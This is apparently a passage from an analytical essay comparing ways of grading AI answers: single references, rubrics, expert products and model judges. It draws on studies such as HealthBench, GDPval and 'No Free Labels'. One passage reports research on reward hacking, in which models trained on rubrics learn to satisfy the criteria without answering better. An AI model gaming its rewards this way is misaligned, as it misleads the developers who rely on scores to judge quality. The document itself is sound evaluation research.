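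In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference was a clinician's judgment. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, though about a quarter of those surveyed had no chance to read it. AMIE matched the untested diagnoses slightly more often than the tested ones. The untested cases may have been easier to diagnose, but the clinicians may also have anchored on AMIE's list, and wherever one adopted its suggestion, the reference was partly AMIE's own answer.

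The same study did not designate any treatment plan as the correct one. Three physicians compared AMIE's plan with the clinician's without knowing the source of either. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

### Physicians' answers and physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, grades whole responses to medical questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they also wrote 48,562 grading criteria, or about ten per conversation.

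Physicians also wrote responses, which were scored against the same criteria. According to The Decoder, in tests with models from September 2024, physicians who wrote without help scored lowest, while those who edited a model's response improved it. By April 2025, unedited responses from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians' responses. By the benchmark's measure, an unaided physician's answer would have been a poor reference from the start, and a model response edited by a physician would have been better than the models' own responses for only about seven months.

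The criteria avoid this problem because a response can meet more of them than any physician's answer does. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that the grader decides whether the response meets it. The score is the net points earned divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache that has lasted three days. An invented rubric might give 8 points for naming the warning signs that call for urgent care, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for suggesting a safe painkiller, and deduct 7 for promising that nothing serious is wrong. The positive points total 17.

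| Response | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs and asks about other symptoms | 13 | 76% |
| Does both and suggests a painkiller, but promises that nothing serious is wrong | 10 | 59% |
| Names the warning signs and suggests keeping a headache diary | 8 | 47% |

The wording and order of a response don't affect its score. The headache diary is sensible advice, but it gets no credit because nobody listed it.

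Physicians do badly on criteria written by physicians, probably partly because listing everything a good reply could include is easier than writing a reply that includes it all. Doctors also don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, as OpenAI acknowledges. Length may matter too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria reward the presence of some content and 22.5% reward its absence, so a long response has more chances to earn points. The low scores therefore don't show that the physicians' advice was wrong.

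In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, for questions that clinicians ask. Responses from physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version built for clinicians. About a third of the conversations came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, so any resulting bias should have favoured the physicians.

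In a later comparison, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 whole responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those that other physicians had written without AI. The newsletter AI-Rx objects that such ratings probably measure communication rather than clinical reasoning. The objection is reasonable, given how much an assertive tone misled crowdworkers. But these raters were physicians, and they also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and referrals. The ratings are decent evidence that a typical physician's written answer is no longer a safe standard for judging a chatbot's, though they don't show that the models would make better decisions in a clinic.

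Other medical benchmarks have also stopped matching responses to one answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations in China, explains that several replies may be clinically appropriate at the same point in a consultation. A model drafted criteria from the original physician's reply. Physicians then revised or removed any that were too specific to that reply, a step missing from the fact checklists for news summaries.

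A rubric still leaves some judgment to the grader. To check OpenAI's model grader, physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether responses met one of 34 shared criteria. The Decoder reports that the model matched physicians about as closely as they matched one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got a score of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. Physicians evidently still disagree fairly often about whether a response meets a given criterion.

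### Expert work as a competitor

For office work, OpenAI had experts produce complete answers but did not treat them as correct. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), it recruited professionals averaging 14 years' experience to turn real work from 44 occupations into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants, and human reviewers checked each task an average of five times.

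Writing the human reference answer for one of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public took about a day's work on average. The paper gives the average as 404 minutes in one place and 9.49 hours in another, without explaining the difference.

Graders from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. One of these was the human product, and the graders were not told to prefer it. Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons that bear on this choice. The first is that experts judge such work partly on structure, style and relevance, which have no single right answer. The second is that a win rate against a person has no ceiling, so it can still measure progress after models overtake the person.

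The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. If graders had treated the human product as the correct answer, a model could at best have tied. But the blinding was imperfect. Graders may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, on a measure that counts a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. Experienced professionals often can't agree that a colleague's work beats a model's, which is a good reason not to tell graders that the colleague's work is better.

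### What one judgment costs

The cost of a judgment has two parts:

cost per judgment = R/n + t

Here R is the cost of producing the reference, n is the number of judgments that use it, and t is the cost of the grader's time for one judgment. If three people grade the same response, that counts as three judgments.

Patwardhan and colleagues value the average human product at $361 and a grader's time at $86, for 109 minutes of work. These figures use median wages, which probably understate what such experienced people cost, and they leave out the reviews. If a grader used the human product once, the judgment would cost $447. OpenAI collected nine judgments per task for each model, which brings the cost down to

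361/9 + 86 ≈ $126

With all seven models, each human product is used in 63 judgments, and the cost per judgment falls to about $92, of which the reference makes up only 6%. Across the 220 tasks, the human products are worth about $79,000, while 13,860 judgments at $86 each would cost roughly $1.2 million. The true grading cost was probably lower, because $86 is the average for a grader's first look at a task and later looks should go faster. Still, on a benchmark that tests many models, the graders' time costs far more than the references.

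Other projects have published what their expert material cost:

- *Remote Labor Index* (2025) collected finished freelance projects that took an average of 28.9 hours and cost $633. The median was much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200.
- *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts in turn work on a reference answer and rubric for each question. This cost about $154,000 for 872 questions, or $177 each.
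- *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) needed 919 hours of clinicians' time for 3,108 rubrics. At $100 an hour, each took 17.7 minutes and cost $29.50.

The table shows how much each of these adds to the cost of a judgment, before the grader's time.

| Expert material | Used once | Used 9 times | Used 63 times | Used 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance project | $633 | $70 | $10 | $0.63 |
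| Office product | $361 | $40 | $5.73 | $0.36 |
| Legal answer and rubric | $177 | $20 | $2.81 | $0.18 |
| Clinical rubric | $29.50 | $3.28 | $0.47 | $0.03 |

Benchmarks fall toward the right of the table. A year after GDPval appeared, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's human products to test newer systems, with a model as the judge. Experts can also write one rubric for several related tasks, as they did for each group of six financial tasks in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026). Even so, preparing the 20 groups, including the files and reference answers, took about 1,200 hours, or ten hours per task.

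When people grade responses for training data, they may judge the responses to a prompt once and never return to it, so an expert answer written for that prompt may be used in only one round of grading. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. At $29.50 each, a separate rubric for every response would have cost about $21 million.

For a prompt used once, the organisers could spend the money on more raters instead. Suppose that a physician earning $100 an hour needs ten minutes to compare two answers, which costs about $17. Adding a $29.50 rubric raises this to $46, enough to pay for nearly three physicians without one. The invented rater in the first section was right 72.5% of the time without a reference. If three such raters made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right in

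0.725³ + 3 × 0.725² × 0.275 ≈ 81%

of cases. With a reference, one rater was right 90% of the time when most correct answers resembled it, but only 70% when few did. On these numbers, extra raters are the better purchase for open-ended tasks, and a reference is better for questions with a definite answer. But a majority vote doesn't remove biases that the raters share.

A reference may also save grading time. If a $29.50 rubric saved a $100-an-hour physician two minutes per judgment, it would pay for itself after nine judgments. None of these projects measured whether a reference saves time, and checking a dozen criteria could take longer than forming an overall impression.

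Automation affects both the number of responses a rubric can grade and the cost of writing it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model judge applies a rubric written for each prompt, so one rubric can grade as many responses as the developers generate. Models can also write the rubrics, at a cost of $0.02 each in the clinical project. This saves money only if the criteria are sound, because training with a flawed rubric repeats the same mistake for every response to the prompt.

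### One reference, several references or a rubric

These aids differ in how they treat correct alternatives as well as in cost.

| Standard | What it costs | What happens to a correct alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | One expert answer | The rater must decide without help whether the difference matters |
| Several references | Roughly another expert answer for each | It passes more often, but only if it is close to one of them |
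| List of required facts | One reference, plus 2 to 5 minutes for a short news summary | Wording doesn't matter, but different content loses marks |
| Rubric | From about 18 minutes for a clinical case to several experts' work for a legal question | It can earn full marks if the criteria allow for it, but gets no credit for merits that nobody listed |

Several references are easy to write when each is a single phrase, like AMIE's acceptable diagnoses, but rarely practical when each takes a day to produce. Even five good business plans would leave out other good ones.

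A rubric suits open-ended work best because its author can choose what to leave open. For example, a criterion can require a reasoned recommendation without specifying what to recommend. It can also penalise harmful content, which a list of required facts can't do. For *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria written by other experts were valid. That figure doesn't show that the criteria cover everything important or that graders apply them correctly.

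Expert rubrics are expensive, and *ProfBench* (2025) notes that benchmarks of this kind tend to be small because each task takes a long time and suitable professionals are hard to recruit.

Training on a rubric also gives a model an incentive to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found this on its own medical rubrics, where 90.2% of the criteria rewarded answers for including content. The same patterns were weaker on HealthBench, and the paper links this difference to HealthBench's larger share of criteria for things to avoid.

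### References weaker than the response

A reference can be useful without being the best possible answer. An accountant comparing two budgets will notice if the totals differ and can work out which is right, even if the human version has the uglier layout. When experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost in GDPval, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic". The models in that study sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and a rater with nothing to compare against can easily miss such errors. Helping raters catch them is the best argument for an imperfect reference, though nobody has tested how many more they catch with a colleague's version at hand.

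The argument fails if raters reward resemblance to the reference. If they score each response by how close its quality is to the reference's, a response that is already better than the reference loses points as it improves. On HealthBench Professional, the physicians' responses scored 43.7, the clinicians' version of GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. With the physicians' responses as the reference, these raters would prefer Grok to GPT-5.4, because Grok is 7.6 points from the physicians and GPT-5.4 is 15.3 points away. A reward model trained on their choices would reinforce the same preference.

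Real raters are unlikely to be so mechanical. A physician's answer can also be less complete than a model's and still give the right dose. The danger depends on what the organisers tell raters to do with the reference. Raters can safely use it to check a fact or calculation. If they must use it to judge overall quality, they need permission to say the response is better than the reference, as GDPval's graders had. The poorly rated human references in the study by Hosking and colleagues suggest that the problem isn't confined to medicine or to recent models.

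Weak references also limit how far organisers can spread the cost. Reusing a reference for years lowers its cost per use, but models may surpass it in that time. A confirmed diagnosis stays right however good the models become. Rubrics also seem to last longer than written answers. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, well after models had surpassed the physicians' own responses.

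Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human experts' work in GDPval with work from stronger models over time. This would keep the comparison demanding and cost far less than a day of an expert's time. But graders would then be comparing one model's work with another's, and might miss mistakes that both models make.

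## Model judges: right, wrong and missing references

Developers now use model judges for much of their grading. A model can grade the same response with a correct reference, a wrong one and no reference, without remembering its earlier grades, so researchers have run experiments on models that almost nobody has run on people. The results are evidence about models, and most measure how often a judge agrees with human raters. That agreement comes close to accuracy only where experts graded questions with one right answer.

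### Questions the judge could not answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model judge has to know the answer to a question to grade responses to it. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, and rewrote the original references, which GPT-4 had written. Of those 40 originals, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each response.

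Five of the models then judged whether single responses were correct. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table shows three judges' chance-corrected agreement with the human labels, split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
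|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

When a judge had answered a question wrong itself, its verdicts on that question without a reference were little better than chance. The human reference removed most of this weakness, and the small Qwen model with a reference agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one. The judges date from 2024, and a stronger model would get fewer of these questions wrong, but developers also need judges for questions at the limit of what models can do.

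GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels rose by 0.13 on questions it had answered correctly and by 0.65 on the others. Some of this gain may come from a shared standard, because the people who labelled the responses had the same human-written references. But a shared standard should raise agreement on both kinds of question, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

In a human version of this experiment, raters would first take the test, and then a random half of them would receive the references. Separate experts would determine the correct verdicts. Steyvers and colleagues' participants also did little better than chance without a reference, but nobody has broken down such results by what each rater knew.

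*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation for the judges' weakness. Without a reference, a judge has to solve the question and compare the response with its own solution. Suppose that it solves a four-option question with probability c, spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, and accepts any response that matches its own answer. It then accepts

right answers at rate c, and wrong answers at rate (1 − c)/3

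With c = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With c = 0.25, it accepts 25% of each, so it can't tell them apart. The theory doesn't cover cases where checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, such as when the answer has the wrong units.

It also assumes that the judge and the model it grades make independent mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly approved their own responses more often than other models' responses, as would happen if a model repeated its mistakes when grading. Using the judge's own answer as the reference made this bias worse.

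### Lenient without a reference, strict with one

Real judges tend to be too lenient when they have no reference. This theory instead predicts that a weak judge would reject nearly every response to a question with no listed options, because two independent answers would rarely match. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in three languages that judges without a reference gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human annotations generally supported the changes. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often a reference typically changes a verdict.

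Other work fits this finding. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that even the latest models of the time were good at recognising correct answers but poor at recognising incorrect ones. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored responses to 5,000 prompts without references, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale. Judges that can't check an answer seem to approve it if it looks good, much as hurried human raters do.

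A model judge that has a reference can err mostly by being too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge marked 624 answers by whether they matched the reference. Compared with human annotators, it was too lenient on 5 and too strict on 66, mostly because the list of references was incomplete. Its verdicts were therefore good evidence when it found a match but much weaker evidence when it didn't.

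Human raters would remember their first verdict, so testing how often a reference changes verdicts would require separate groups of raters with and without the reference.

### A reference that names the wrong answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judges would follow false references. They took short factual questions and replaced each correct answer with either a plausible wrong answer or a random one of the same type. For example, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon was replaced with either Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For each question, the judges graded one response that gave the real answer and one that gave the replacement.

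Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference. The table shows the share of such verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the original references and with the false ones.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0%, then 36.2% | 92.0%, then 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5%, then 49.8% | 99.1%, then 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6%, then 49.3% | 91.7%, then 72.6% |
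| Qwen 3 30B with reasoning | 99.0%, then 85.2% | 99.2%, then 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6%, then 95.3% | 99.4%, then 98.1% |

The judges most often failed by rejecting a response that matched the false reference. Some also approved the real answer when the reference contradicted it. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%, so Llama, which scored 36.2%, must have approved the real answer at least 28% of the time.

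Several results suggest that the judges were relying on their own knowledge. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and small on questions about facts that change quickly, where a judge's knowledge is probably weaker.

Firmer instructions helped only partly. On SciQ with random replacements, they cut GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o follow plausible replacements more closely.

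Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of current judges, but in their own results GPT-5 loses at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. They also treat every departure from the reference as a failure. That is right if the facts have changed since the judge was trained. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that ignores it gives the correct verdict, while GPT-5 would repeat the reference's mistakes because it follows the reference.

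Krumdick and colleagues tested more realistic wrong references. People edited the worked answers to add an error that changed the result, but kept the original style. The next table gives the five judges' combined agreement with the human labels on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
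| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, with an error added | 0.21 |

The judges did much worse with a subtly wrong reference than with none, mainly because they rejected correct responses, although they sometimes identified the error and overruled the reference. Together with Lee and colleagues' results, this suggests that judges mostly ignore obviously absurd references and follow believable mistakes that an expert might make.

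Writing, cleaning and verifying each question and its answer took the professionals about an hour. The verified GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the human-written references, and the margins of error overlap, so organisers may be able to save the time spent writing answers. The faulty MT-Bench references show that someone still has to check them.

To repeat this test with human raters, researchers would plant errors in some references and record how well each rater already knew the subject. People often follow wrong suggestions from a model, but no one appears to have given them the same false references as the model judges. Researchers would also have to decide whether raters may overrule a reference, because this determines which verdicts count as correct.

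### Responses rewritten to resemble the reference

A correct reference can also mislead a judge. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,056 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. A model, instructed to keep the meaning the same, rewrote the weaker response to share features with the reference. The table shows how often three judges still scored the better response higher, first without the reference and then with it.

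| Judge | Original pairs | Weaker response rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2%, then 74.0% | 59.7%, then 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3%, then 72.9% | 64.3%, then 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6%, then 76.3% | 64.9%, then 63.9% |

The reference raised the judges' accuracy on the original pairs and lowered it on the rewritten ones. But rewriting lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points even when the judges had no reference, a larger drop than the reference caused. Some rewrites may have improved the weaker response by borrowing from a good answer, which would make the old label wrong.

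The evidence from olympiad mathematics is stronger, because an error in a proof is an error whatever the proof's style. Li and colleagues used official solutions as references and counted how often a judge that had found an error later missed it. GPT-4o-mini missed 8% of these errors when the solution being graded was unaltered and 55% when it was rewritten in the reference's format. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, missed 11% when the solution was unaltered and 47% when the rewrite borrowed from the reference's method.

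Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable. That holds for many of their comparisons, but not for format in mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini did worst. On the rewritten pairs, the reference reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy more than DeepSeek-V3's, but R1 was still slightly more accurate.

These experiments show that judges approve flawed work because it resembles the reference. Li and colleagues also define the bias to include penalising valid work that differs from the reference, but they did not test correct solutions that used another method, so their results provide little evidence about false rejection. A study with human raters should test for both errors. Raters competent in the subject would grade flawed solutions in original and rewritten form, along with correct solutions that use an unexpected method, and half of the raters would have the reference. The translation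 studies come closest to this design, but they changed the reference or the rater's materials, not the style of the response.

### References for open-ended requests

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, tested model judges with human-written references on requests such as writing a poem or suggesting what to look for in a car. Sixteen screened annotators compared 1,752 pairs of responses, and each pair received four verdicts. The annotators never saw the references, so any gain in a judge's agreement with them can't be explained by both using the same reference. For some of the tasks, the table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the annotators and how often the annotators agreed with one another.

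| Task | Judge without reference | Judge with reference | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| Generation, such as poems | 64.1% | 70.3% | 66.3% |
| Summaries | 68.0% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| All 11 tasks | 66.2% | 67.9% | 67.0% |

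The reference helped most on questions about a supplied text, which usually have a definite answer, and slightly reduced agreement on brainstorming. The gain on generation and the loss on fact checking don't fit that pattern. With an average of about 160 pairs per task, differences of several points could be due to chance. The annotators agreed with each other only about two-thirds of the time, so these figures measure whether a judge shares people's preferences, not whether it is right.

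The smallest judge did worse with a reference, falling from 58.7% to 56.8%, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use one. Shi and colleagues found that their references raised judges' average agreement with people by about 5 points, and that weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

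The instructions may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues' prompt told judges to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. Older prompts that included the same references with less guidance raised agreement by about one point at most. A prompt that simply asked which response was more similar to the reference raised agreement by 4 points for judges weaker than GPT-4o, which had written the references. For those judges, open bias toward the reference was better than having no reference. When GPT-4o was the judge, judging by similarity lowered its agreement from 86.8% to 84.6%.

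References also helped judges somewhat more when people had written or corrected them. Lyu and colleagues found that human-written references helped every judge more than ones by GPT-4 Turbo, even though judges strongly preferred models' responses to the human ones in direct comparisons. Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for a set of deliberately tricky requests. GPT-4o's agreement with people on this set was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own and 88.4% with the corrected ones.

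Even a correct reference can fail to help a model judge, or can make it less precise. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. With only a correct reference summary, a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither a reference nor the article. Giving the judge the article improved its precision, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain, so far more of its complaints were unfounded. The judge may have treated facts missing from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

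A human trial of open-ended grading would need four groups of raters, one shown the source, one the reference, one both and one neither. It would also need experts to mark the real errors in each response. The 2022 study of news summaries had no expert verdicts and no group that saw both texts.

### Training on the verdicts

Shi and colleagues also trained two small models on judgments made with references. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote references for 60,000 requests for about $40 in total. Each small model first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five responses to every request, judged them in pairs itself, and trained on the best and worst. The scores below come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another model compares responses with GPT-4's.

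| Training | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then using a separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the improvement after imitation came from self-judging. References added 2 to 6 points, enough to match a reward model trained on outside feedback. When the references came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, Llama gained only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Shi and colleagues found a substantial benefit on coding and mathematics, and a smaller one for Qwen on creative tasks.

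These results don't show that the models became more accurate, because models also graded the benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 itself scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a small model could raise its scores just by becoming more like the references. Rewarding Llama only for using the same words as the references raised its Arena-Hard score from 42.2 to 52.1.

To repeat this with human raters, developers would collect verdicts on the same responses from raters with and without references, train one model on each set of verdicts, and have independent experts check the results. OpenAI's work on code critics came closest to this, but it changed the training data as well as the information raters had.

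### Where people and judges differ

A judge model may apply a reference more strictly than people given the same one. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with access to the official answers and the relevant documents. A judge model agreed with them on 88.3% of answers. It rejected 15% of the answers they accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. The disputed answers were often true but less specific than the official ones.

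Whether that is a mistake depends on the grading rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024) requires human raters to reject "December" when the reference is "December 20". Under those rules, some of the judge's extra rejections would be correct.

Model judges can also agree with one another when human graders disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave it a 1 considered its omission of a section of the law decisive. All three models identified the same omission but treated it as a modest flaw.

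The human scores average 5.3, and the models came close to that, though no single examiner did. One answer can't show how often this happens, but if the strict examiner was right about the law, all three models were too lenient. Adding another of these models would have hidden the disagreement that more examiners might have exposed.
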